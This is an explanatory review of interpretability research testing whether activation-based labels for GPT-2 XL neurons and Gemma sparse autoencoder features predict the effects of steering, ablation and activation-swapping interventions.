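# Evidence that activation-based feature labels fail to predict causal effects

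## How features are labelled and how a label can be tested against interventions

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another language model do. Researchers call these parts features, and the short description of a feature is its label. Most labels are based only on texts that strongly activate the feature. But people often use labels to choose which feature to turn up while the model runs, hoping that the model's writing will change to match the label. This works only if a label written from a feature's activations also predicts how the output changes when someone intervenes on the feature. Since 2023, experimenters have tested this by amplifying features, removing them or swapping their values between texts.

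### Neurons, encoders and decoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. The model converts the final layer's list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists. Neurons are hard to label because most respond to several kinds of text with little in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

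A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation list $v$ as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are in use at any one token:

$$z_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot v + c_j), \qquad v \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak values to zero, and $c_j$ and $b$ are learned constants. The vectors $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the feature's encoder and decoder directions. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, one of which has 131,000 features, fewer than 60 features are active at a time.

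The encoder direction determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the activations that later layers receive. Training adjusts the two together so that the sum reproduces $v$, but the equations don't require them to point the same way. The texts that activate a feature are therefore evidence about its encoder direction, while amplifying the feature moves the model's activations along its decoder direction. A neuron has a similar split between its incoming and outgoing weights.

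### From activations to a label

The standard labelling method, MaxAct, goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 explained the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 on which a given neuron was most active.

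Paulo and colleagues built a version of this procedure for SAE features. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded every feature's activation at every token. In the 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features per layer never activated in that sample. For each remaining feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and listed the strength of each activation. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then summarised the pattern in a sentence or so. From excerpts containing "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "return", it produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

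A feature's label depends a good deal on which excerpts the summarising model is given. Using only the strongest activations tends to give narrow labels. One feature was labelled as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects, but excerpts from the whole range of activations showed that it also responds to "buff" and to Buffy, the television character. The wider sample can also give a worse label than the strongest excerpts do. For a feature that concerns food, particularly leftovers, it led the summarising model to write a vague sentence about prepositions and articles.

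### What simulation and fuzzing scores measure

Common checks on a label written this way use the same kind of data that the label was written from. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model receives the label and a text and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between those predictions and the real activations.

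Fuzzing is a related test that takes less compute. The scoring model is given the label and excerpts with some tokens marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI described taking seven excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. It marked five correctly and, in the other two, marked tokens where the feature was inactive. Guessing scores about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for labels of the 131,000-feature SAE, against 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

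Fuzzing and simulation scores mostly agree (a rank correlation of 0.75 over 800 labels), but they differ on some features. A label about web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked link is much easier than predicting which part of the link activates the feature. EleutherAI also found on inspection that its scoring model did well on correctly marked excerpts but very poorly on wrongly marked ones, so a high fuzzing score may partly reflect the model's tendency to accept wrong markings.

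Neither score uses the output of the model under study. The scorer only compares the label with a record of activations, which is why Paulo and colleagues call such scores correlational. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation when it announced the 2023 work, giving the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

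Bills and colleagues did try a score that touches the output. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved, relative to the movement when the neuron is held at its average value $\mu$. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

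where $m(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations, and AvgJSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens. The calculation is expensive, and Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, having found it a reasonable proxy. But even this score does not check whether the label describes the neuron's effect. If "full stops" predicts the activations perfectly, the numerator is zero and the score is 1, whatever the neuron goes on to do.

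### Three claims in one label

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, open with a feature that shows how much room this leaves. It activates on competitive, mostly business text, with excerpts such as "only way Amazon wins this game" and "a full out bidding war". MaxAct gives it a label about bidding and offers within a competitive context. The tokens that the feature promotes are "war", "wars", "War" and the words for war in Russian and Spanish. Putting the two sides together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read it as a feature that promotes the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". (The token list in their illustration comes from the model's weights, by a method called VocabProj; another method, TokenChange, gets such a list by amplifying the feature.)

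A reader could take the bidding label as an input claim, about what activates the feature, which is reasonable given the excerpts shown. Someone who plans to steer the model would take it as an output claim and expect amplifying the feature to make the model write about bids and offers, but the token list suggests that the text would be about war. The label could also be read as a reliance claim, that the model depends on this feature for a particular task. The label doesn't name a task, so the experimenter has to choose one, such as completing "the two companies got into a bidding" with "war".

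The input claim and the output claim can differ more than in the war example. EleutherAI describes a feature in the small model Pythia that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the labelling model found no meaningful pattern. The feature promotes the tokens "her", "she" and "herself", so it can be described clearly from its output effects but not from its activating texts.

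### Which intervention tests which claim

Testing an input claim requires no intervention. Simulation and fuzzing both test input claims, as does a check used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In their check, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that do not, and the label passes if the feature is more active on average on the sentences that fit. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues set a stricter standard in what they call the observational mode. The neuron should activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others.

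The other two claims need someone to change the feature and watch the output. For an SAE feature the usual interventions share one form,

$$v' = v + (t - z_j)\, d_j$$

in which the experimenter moves the feature from its natural activation $z_j$ to a target value $t$ and leaves everything else in place. What differs is the target.

**Steering** amplifies the feature. Clamping sets $t$ to the same high value at every token, while additive steering adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the existing activation. To test the output claim, the experimenter gives the model an open-ended prompt, amplifies the feature and checks whether the text moves towards what the label names. Sometimes it clearly does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up made the model talk about the bridge, so the same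 label fit both the input claim and the output claim.

**Ablation** removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting $t$ to zero, or for neurons often to an average value. Paulo and colleagues add back the part of $v$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the intervention doesn't delete it too. Ablation tests the reliance claim. If the probability of "war" after "bidding" drops once the feature is removed, the model was using the feature there. If the probability doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the feature, because another feature may supply the same word. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as suggesting that a feature is necessary on the texts tested, and steering as suggesting that it is sufficient in a given context. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, clamping it far above its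 natural range may make the model write a lot about war, even though the model hardly depends on it at ordinary values.

**An interchange intervention** sets $t$ to the value that the feature takes on a different input. For a hypothetical neuron labelled "female names", the experimenter could run the model on "Maria said that" but give the neuron the value it takes on "David said that". If the neuron carries the information that the model uses to choose a pronoun, "he" should become more likely and "she" less likely. Swapping in the value from "Anna said that" should leave the pronoun unchanged. This tests reliance more strictly than ablation does, because the label has to predict both the direction of the change and the cases where no change should occur. In their intervention mode, Huang and colleagues treat a label this way, as a claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept.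 The substituted value is also one that the model produces on real text, which may not be true of a high clamping value. A null result still applies only to that neuron. If fifty neurons share the information about gender, swapping one may do very little.

### Matching the strength of interventions

The choice of steering strength can spoil any comparison between features. Features differ in their natural range and in how sensitive later layers are to them, so a clamping value that barely changes the output for one feature can ruin it for another. Strong steering can also make a feature look interpretable when it isn't, because the model emits the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues point out that such an intervention is trivially easy to describe.

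Their remedy is to compare interventions of equal strength, and to measure strength at the output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which registers how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an intervention $I$ on prompts $x$ from a set $\pi$, the strength is

$$\sigma(I;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot|x)\big)\right], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

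with $p$ the model's normal next-token probabilities and $p_I$ those under the intervention. For each feature they search for the push that brings this number to within 10% of a chosen target.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose clamping values to reach target divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. If a model split its probability evenly between two next words, a shift to roughly 81% and 19% would give a divergence of 0.25, using natural logarithms, and a shift to 90% and 10% would give 0.5. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features of Gemma-2 2B. The results were similar, but the text deteriorated, in one case repeating the word "purchase", so they kept the lower targets.

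Matching features by KL equalises how much they change the model's output, but not what kind of change they make. At a KL of 0.5, one feature may mostly affect the probability of a single word, while another slightly shifts the probabilities of hundreds of unrelated tokens, and a reader would notice only the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also calibrate on a single next-token prediction, averaged over their prompts, and then let the model write up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped throughout. Two features matched on that first prediction can therefore differ in the size of their effects by the end of the passage.

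## GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, tested by swapping activations

The neuron explanations were the largest set of automatic labels for a language model when OpenAI released them in May 2023. Huang and colleagues audited them later that year, first against the neurons' activations and then by swapping neuron values between texts. The audit raised a difficulty that recurs in later experiments. When a label fails to predict an effect, the description may be bad, or the neuron may do very little by itself. The audit itself is now dated, because GPT-2 XL is from 2019 and much of the later work labels SAE features instead of neurons.

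### The 2023 dataset and its ablation check

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with a feed-forward block of 6,400 neurons. OpenAI published a GPT-4 label for all 307,200 neurons, with a simulation score for each label. Most of the scores were poor. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 in layer 10 and note that scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, by GPT-4's estimate, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

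Accounts differ on how many excerpts GPT-4 saw for each neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports five, not 20.

The release also contained information about outputs. A copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a file of "output weights" for each neuron. For a token $t$ the output weight is

$$w_{\text{out}}(t) = d \cdot (g \odot u_t)$$

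where $d$ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, $g$ the scaling in the model's final normalisation step, and $u_t$ the model's vector for the token. This is essentially VocabProj applied to a neuron. So anyone with the dataset could have set a neuron's label beside the tokens that the neuron directly promotes.

The OpenAI team used the ablation score it proposed, although Atkinson and Feucht write at one point that it did not. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jeff Wu built the ablation code and ran the first scoring experiments, and Dan Mossing ran the final ones.

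A rough calculation shows why the ablation score should agree with the simulation score. Let $n$ be the neuron's real activation on a text, $s$ the simulated one and $\mu$ the average. For small changes, the divergence between two outputs grows with the square of the change in activation, multiplied by some sensitivity $c$ that depends on the text. If $c$ is the same for every text it cancels, and the ablation score becomes

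$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s-n)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(\mu-n)^2]}$$

This is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the simulation explains. For a well-calibrated simulation, it equals the square of the correlation, so a label with a simulation score of 0.8 would get an ablation score of about 0.64. If $c$ varies, the ablation score gives more weight to texts on which the neuron matters more. Either way, the team's one interventional check still mostly tested how well the simulation matched the neuron's activations.

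### Precision and recall of the best labels

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, so their audit covers only the most successful labels. They treated each label $E$ as naming a set of strings, $[\![E]\!]$. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" names a set that includes "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". They tested the claim that the neuron's activation $a(q)$ is above zero exactly when the string $q$ is in $[\![E]\!]$.

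To see whether the neuron activates on everything in the set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. To see whether it activates on anything else, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. The two measures are

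$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\{q \in [\![E]\!] : a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q \in [\![E]\!]\}|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|\{q \in [\![E]\!] : a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q : a(q)>0\}|}$$

The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, with a mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random, F1 was zero, so the labels carried some information. But the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the strings that fitted their labels, and about half of the strings that activated them did not fit the labels.

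Some of the errors suggest what the neurons were responding to. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days of the week that did not follow "on". Another neuron's label was about small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, and the neuron activated about equally on both. In a sample of 100 labels with errors of this kind, at least six involved an antonym of the labelled concept. More often, the neuron activated on a second concept that was coherent but unrelated to the label.

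Huang and colleagues trained linear probes, which add up several activations with learned weights, to see whether a group of neurons with similar labels could detect a concept better than one neuron. A probe on one neuron chosen by its label reached an F1 of 0.60, and a probe on 16 such neurons reached 0.73. But a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so choosing them by label added only 0.04. Even 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answers yes would score 0.67 if half of the test strings fit the concept.

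The test counts any activation above zero, so if a neuron responds strongly to years and faintly to many other things, each faint response lowers recall. A simulation score gives such responses little weight. This difference explains some of the gap between the two kinds of score, but it can't explain the loss of precision, which comes from strings that fit the explanation but did not activate the neuron at all.

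### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect simulation score

Among the 300 sampled labels, all of which had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of -0.1 with the simulation score. This suggests that among high-scoring labels, a higher score doesn't indicate a more accurate label. Simulation scores may still help distinguish good labels from terrible ones, since correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak.

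Huang and colleagues use a made-up neuron that activates only on "2000" to explain how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4 labels it "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, and a test with equal numbers of the two years would give it a precision of 0.50.

The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random from the corpus. The first five contain "2000", and the simulating model correctly predicts activity there. The mistake can only show up if "2001" happens to occur in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the probability of that is

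$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the mistake goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time, and the label can get a perfect score. This assumes that "2001" doesn't appear in the top excerpts next to "2000", though it sometimes would. Drawing more random excerpts would help only slowly, since most words are rare in any large corpus. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing test sentences from the label, so that half of them would contain "2001".

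Scoring can miss recall errors in a similar way. If the neuron also activated moderately on "pizza", the top excerpts would still all be about the year 2000, so scoring would reveal the error only if it happened to include a text about pizza.

### Encoded and used

Even a perfect score on this first test would not show whether the neuron matters to the output. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model *encodes* from information that it *uses*. A neuron encodes the concept of a year if someone who sees only its activation can tell whether the text mentions a year. The model uses the neuron for that concept if later layers depend on the activation when they produce an answer about years, which is what a reliance claim asserts. A neuron can encode a concept without the model using it for that concept, for instance if later layers ignore the activation.

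To test whether the model uses the neuron's value, they chose tasks whose answer depends on the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2024", and given "The year after 2000 is", it should answer "2001". The interchange intervention runs the model on the first prompt (the base, $b$) but replaces the neuron's value with its value from the second (the source, $s$). If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024" or gives a third answer, the neuron does not carry the year in a form the model uses for this task.

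Huang and colleagues write the requirement as

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M(s)$ is the model's full state on the source, $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ is its state on the base with the neuron's value swapped in, and $\tau$ reads off the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the percentage of prompt pairs for which this holds. If 64 pairs out of 256 gave the source's answer after the swap, IIA would be 25%.

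The same measure also works for a group of neurons. To compute IIA@K, the experimenter ranks the neurons by how confidently some method associates them with the concept, then swaps the activations of the top K percent at the same time. Huang and colleagues used values of K from 1 to 100. In a single layer of GPT-2 XL, 1% is 64 neurons.

They grouped labels with roughly the same meaning, so "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" both counted as numbers. Six such concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, and each concept had two tasks.

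| Concept | Share of all labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; judging whether one year comes before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Putting a verb in the past tense; telling transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming the place that a politician governed |
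| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a verb's tense; giving the next day of the week |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choosing "was" or "were"; choosing a matching pronoun |

For each task, the researchers confirmed that GPT-2 XL answered correctly on at least 30 different fillings of the template, then paired the filled templates at random to make 256 base and source prompts. They swapped activations at the word that expresses the concept in layers 1 to 24, and at the last token in later layers. They chose these positions based on earlier findings about how information moves through the model and did not search every position, so the experiment could have missed an effect elsewhere in the prompt.

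### Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used GPT-4's labels and their scores, and the second was random. The third, token-activation correlation, used no labels. It ranked a neuron highly if it was active on the tokens that express the concept and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about the same causal effect as random neurons. The exception was numbers, where the labels did better than random choice. Choosing neurons by token-activation correlation worked far better than using the labels on every task. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels would have been about as useful as random choice for deciding which weights to edit.

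Swapping more neurons raised IIA under all three rankings, and swapping whole layers had a strong effect on every task. The first layer mattered most, and the 20% of its neurons with the highest token-activation correlation accounted for 80% of the effect there. In the middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues saw effects only when they swapped several consecutive layers together. They found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

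The comparison between labels and random choice is fairer for some concepts than for others. Labels about plurals make up 0.1% of the total, or about six neurons per layer if they are evenly spread. Even the smallest group in the experiment has 64 neurons per layer, so most neurons in a group "chosen by label" for plurals would have labels about something else, and nobody should expect that group to beat a random one. Time expressions have the same problem. Numbers have more labels than any other concept, which may partly explain why they were the exception. Verbs and locations are better evidence against the labels, because enough neurons have such labels to fill the smallest groups, which still did no better than random ones.

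Another problem is that a label such as "locations" names a category, while the swap only detects neurons that encode which country the prompt names. Both prompts in the capitals task contain a country, so a neuron that only responds to the presence of a place name takes nearly the same value on "Canada" and "France", and swapping it has almost no effect. That neuron might still help the model answer with a city rather than, for example, a colour, but the test wouldn't detect this.

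This objection weakens the result for single neurons more than it weakens the comparison between rankings. Token-activation correlation also selects neurons that respond to the category, and swapping the activations of groups chosen that way did change the answers. So enough of the neurons that respond to a category also distinguished its members to change the answers, but choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels failed to find them.

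### Is the neuron at fault, or the label?

Huang and colleagues take the absence of any single-neuron effect as evidence that neurons are the wrong thing to label. When many neurons share the information, even a perfect description of one wouldn't tell anyone how to change the answer. In the first layer, the groups with most of the effect contained 1,280 neurons, 20% of the layer's 6,400. A result in OpenAI's own paper also suggests that single neurons are a poor fit for short descriptions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team searched layer 10 for directions, which combine many neurons, and adjusted each one until GPT-4 could explain it well. These directions averaged 0.718 on a mix of top and random excerpts, though this score measures how well explanations predict activations, not effects. The suspicion that neurons are the wrong unit also motivated the move to SAE features, which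 Paulo and colleagues later tested with their own interventions.

Neurons can have stronger effects in groups. An exploratory LessWrong post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that small sets of neurons in Gemma-2-2B can shift the output far more than random sets do. The post chose these neurons by multiplying each one's change in activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output. The gradient provides information about a neuron's effects that the text activating it does not. The post's author is fairly confident that such sets exist, but less confident that they are general or that people could make sense of them.

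But the labels were also at fault. A bad choice of unit can't explain why one ranking of neurons beat another, because every method in the audit chose from the same neurons and swapped the same number of them. The correlation method used only activations, as GPT-4 had. Its success means that the activations contained information about which neurons mattered, and that GPT-4 lost much of this information when it turned them into a sentence.

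The direction of the gap is easier to trust than its size. Token-activation correlation used the test prompts themselves, so it found neurons that respond to these countries and years in these sentences. GPT-4 had written its labels months earlier from unrelated text, without reference to any task. A fairer comparison would have ranked neurons by their activations on one set of sentences and swapped activations on another. Activations were a good guide to which neurons mattered on these tasks, but the result doesn't mean that they are enough to establish a neuron's effect in general.

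Part of the shortfall probably comes from showing GPT-4 only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images, and added up the absolute changes. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but also responded to dog-like animals at lower activations, so a label written from the top images would have missed the dogs. The method probably understates the importance of the top images, because adding absolute values lets thousands of tiny changes accumulate even when they have no consistent direction. An image classifier is also very different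 from GPT-2 XL. Still, a label written from a few top excerpts can likewise miss what a neuron responds to at lower activations, which could explain the second concepts that Huang and colleagues kept finding.

The labels are also ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Others follow a general term with a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it is unclear whether the neuron activates on a question mark. A vague label can also fit neurons with different functions. Huang and colleagues give the example of "numerical values", which could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers. Swapping the early neuron's activation at the last token of a prompt, or the later neuron's at the number itself,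 might have no effect even if the model relies on both. They suggest that a programming language might describe neurons better than English, and they are more hopeful about explaining how groups of neurons act together than about labelling neurons one at a time.

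## Intervention scoring of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B

SAE features may be a better unit for labelling than the single neurons that Huang and colleagues tested, but a label can predict a feature's effect only if a person could put that effect into words. Paulo and colleagues (first posted October 2024, published at ICML 2025) tested whether this is possible. They amplified features of Gemma 2 9B, had a language model describe how the output changed, and measured how well the description fitted text Gemma generated under the same amplification. They expected some features with poor activation-based labels to have effects that are easy to describe.

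### The "reputation" feature

One example is feature 157 in an SAE for layer 32. The SAE has 131,000 features, and an average of 51 are active at a time. Activating feature 157 makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

Its detection score is 0.6. Detection is a method related to fuzzing. The scoring model gets the label and several unmarked excerpts, and picks out those that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5. In their main tests of labels, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, so a score of 0.6 would mean about 120 right answers out of 200. The median detection score for SAEs of this size was 0.74, and three quarters of the labels scored at least 0.63.

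A made-up example shows why such a feature is hard to label from its inputs. Suppose it activates on the last word of "the scandal damaged the company's" and of "he refused to risk his good". Those two words have little in common, but in both texts the next word is likely to be about reputation. To identify this pattern, the labelling model has to predict likely next words itself, as Gemma does. Paulo and colleagues argue that this will get harder as models take on more difficult tasks, while the effects of some features may stay easy to describe. They call a feature an output feature if it causes a property of the output that is easy to explain in words. The Pythia feature that promotes "her" and "she" would also be an output feature.

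But the reputation feature does have an accurate input description. Paulo and colleagues write that it activates where the likely next tokens relate to reputation. A label with that description might have scored well above 0.6, so the low score may be partly due to the labelling model.

(Looking up feature 157 on Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE features, leads to a different feature. The site's layer-32 SAE of the same size has an average of 88 active features, not 51.)

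### Amplifying a feature and describing the change

To build prompts for a feature, Paulo and colleagues took passages of web text that activate it and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active, so that it is active only on the last token of the prompt. They left out features that were active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens in their sample, which are about 30% of the features in a typical layer of this SAE.

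They then added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at the last prompt token and at each generated token, up to eight. They used a binary search to find the multiple that gave the target KL divergence. This search is reliable only if a larger multiple always gives a larger divergence. That was not always true, so some features missed the target by more than the intended 10%, and the paper reports the average divergence actually reached. They repeated the experiment at several targets.

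Llama 3.1 8B wrote each feature's description from ten prompts and the tokens that amplifying the feature had boosted most for each prompt. One of the worked examples in its instructions describes a feature as "numbers". Amplifying that feature raises the probability of "4" by 0.11 and of "10" by 0.04 after "Given 4x is less than 10," and raises the probability of "one" by 0.1 after a sentence fragment about insurance claims.

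The lists contain only tokens that became more likely, so a feature that mainly suppresses certain words would probably get a poor description. The descriptions could also reflect the feature's inputs. The instructions are only about outputs, but the describing model has access to the ten prompts, each of which ends on a token that activates the feature.

A second version of the experiment ablated the feature instead of amplifying it, setting its activation to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. This works only because each prompt ends on a token that activates the feature; otherwise there would be nothing to remove. Unlike amplification, ablation has no adjustable strength, so the output changes by however much the feature was contributing. Comparing ablated features therefore mixes up how large their effects are with how easy those effects are to describe.

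### The intervention score

For an intervention $I$, a description $z$ and a set of prompts $\pi$, the intervention score is

$$S(I,z;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\,|\,i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\,|\,g)\big]\Big]$$

$G(x)$ is the set of texts that the model normally generates from prompt $x$, and $G_I(x)$ is the set it generates under the intervention. The probability that a scoring model $M$ assigns to the description $z$ after reading text $i$ is $p_M(z\,|\,i)$. The score is how much less surprising the description is, on average, when the scoring model reads intervention text instead of normal text.

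The scoring model was also Llama 3.1 8B, in its base version, which Paulo and colleagues preferred because its probabilities are better calibrated. The prompt starts with a few worked examples, such as a passage about oranges with the answer "fruits and vegetables". It then gives the passage to be scored, followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the description as the missing phrase.

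Suppose the description is "reputation" and there are two prompts. On the first, the scoring model gives the word a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.02 after amplified text, a gain of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. On the second, the probability falls from 0.002 to 0.001, a change of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The score is the average, about 1.15, so amplification made the description roughly 3.2 times as probable on average ($e^{1.15}$). A score of zero means the description fits the amplified text no better than the normal text.

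A description has a lower maximum score if the scoring model already finds it likely. If "numbers" has a probability of 0.2 after normal text, its score can't exceed $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, while a phrase that starts at 0.001 could reach 6.9. A large difference in score between two features may therefore only reflect how common their descriptions are, even if both descriptions are equally accurate.

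The normal text also comes from a prompt on which the feature is already active. If the reputation feature is having its usual effect, some of the normal continuations will mention reputation too, and the score will measure only the additional effect of strengthening the feature.

### Trained features against random ones

A positive score could arise merely because any strong intervention makes the text odd in a way the describing model can identify, or because the scoring model rates every description as more plausible after odd text. Paulo and colleagues used a separate control for each possibility.

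The first control replaced the trained SAE with a random one. It had 131,072 directions drawn uniformly at random, used the transpose of the encoder as its decoder, and kept only the 50 strongest activations at each token. This sparsity was necessary because the procedure for building prompts requires a feature to be inactive until some token activates it. The second control kept the trained SAE but shuffled the descriptions among its features, separately for each layer and each target divergence.

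At layer 32, trained features scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. The second comparison is more useful for judging labels because the shuffled descriptions have the same mixture of common and rare phrases as the real ones. The bias towards rare phrases therefore can't explain the gap, so the real descriptions must contain some information about their particular features.

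If trained features promote a coherent group of words, that would explain the advantage of stronger interventions. Suppose a feature promotes a single word that normally has a probability of 1%, and all other words shrink in proportion. A KL divergence of about 0.07 raises the word's probability to 10%, so nine out of ten continuations would still start with something else. A divergence of about 0.5 raises it to 42%, which gives the scoring model much more evidence. For a random direction, a stronger intervention mostly produces more of an effect that has no good description.

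Intervention scores for SAE features were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. But the effects of random features stayed uninterpretable even in late layers, so closeness to the output is not enough to make a direction's effects interpretable. The SAE must also have learned directions with more coherent effects than random ones.

### A slightly negative correlation with fuzzing

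Paulo and colleagues also gave each feature an activation-based label and a fuzzing score, then compared the fuzzing score with the feature's intervention score. At layer 32 the two scores had a slight negative correlation. The paper plots the relationship, but its text doesn't give the correlation coefficient or the number of features. The samples of 500 and 800 features in the paper belong to other experiments. The researchers conclude that, on average, features with low fuzzing scores can be explained better through their effects than features with high ones, and that many features the usual method would leave unexplained can be interpreted in terms of the model's output.

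"On average" leaves room for many exceptions. If the correlation were -0.1, for instance, one score would account for only 1% of the variation in the other, and many features would score well on both or badly on both. The lack of a positive correlation is more informative, because people who browse features tend to trust those with high fuzzing scores, and at this layer a high score did not indicate that a feature's effect would be easy to describe.

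Fuzzing scores seem to measure how well a label fits a feature's inputs. In a separate test, people rated how well 81 labels matched the texts that activated the features. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing scores are therefore unlikely to be too noisy to correlate with anything.

Paulo and colleagues favour the explanation that there are different kinds of features. Some respond to an obvious pattern in the text and have diffuse effects, while output features respond to a complicated pattern and promote an obvious group of words. The reputation feature fits this account, but its reported score is for detection, not fuzzing, and the two scores can differ. For example, one label in the same paper, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

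The score's bias towards rare phrases might also contribute. If features that respond to common, easily recognised words tend to get common descriptions of their effects, such as "numbers" or "pronouns", their maximum intervention scores would be lower even when the descriptions are right. Dividing each feature's gain by the largest gain possible for it would help separate this effect from a real difference between features.

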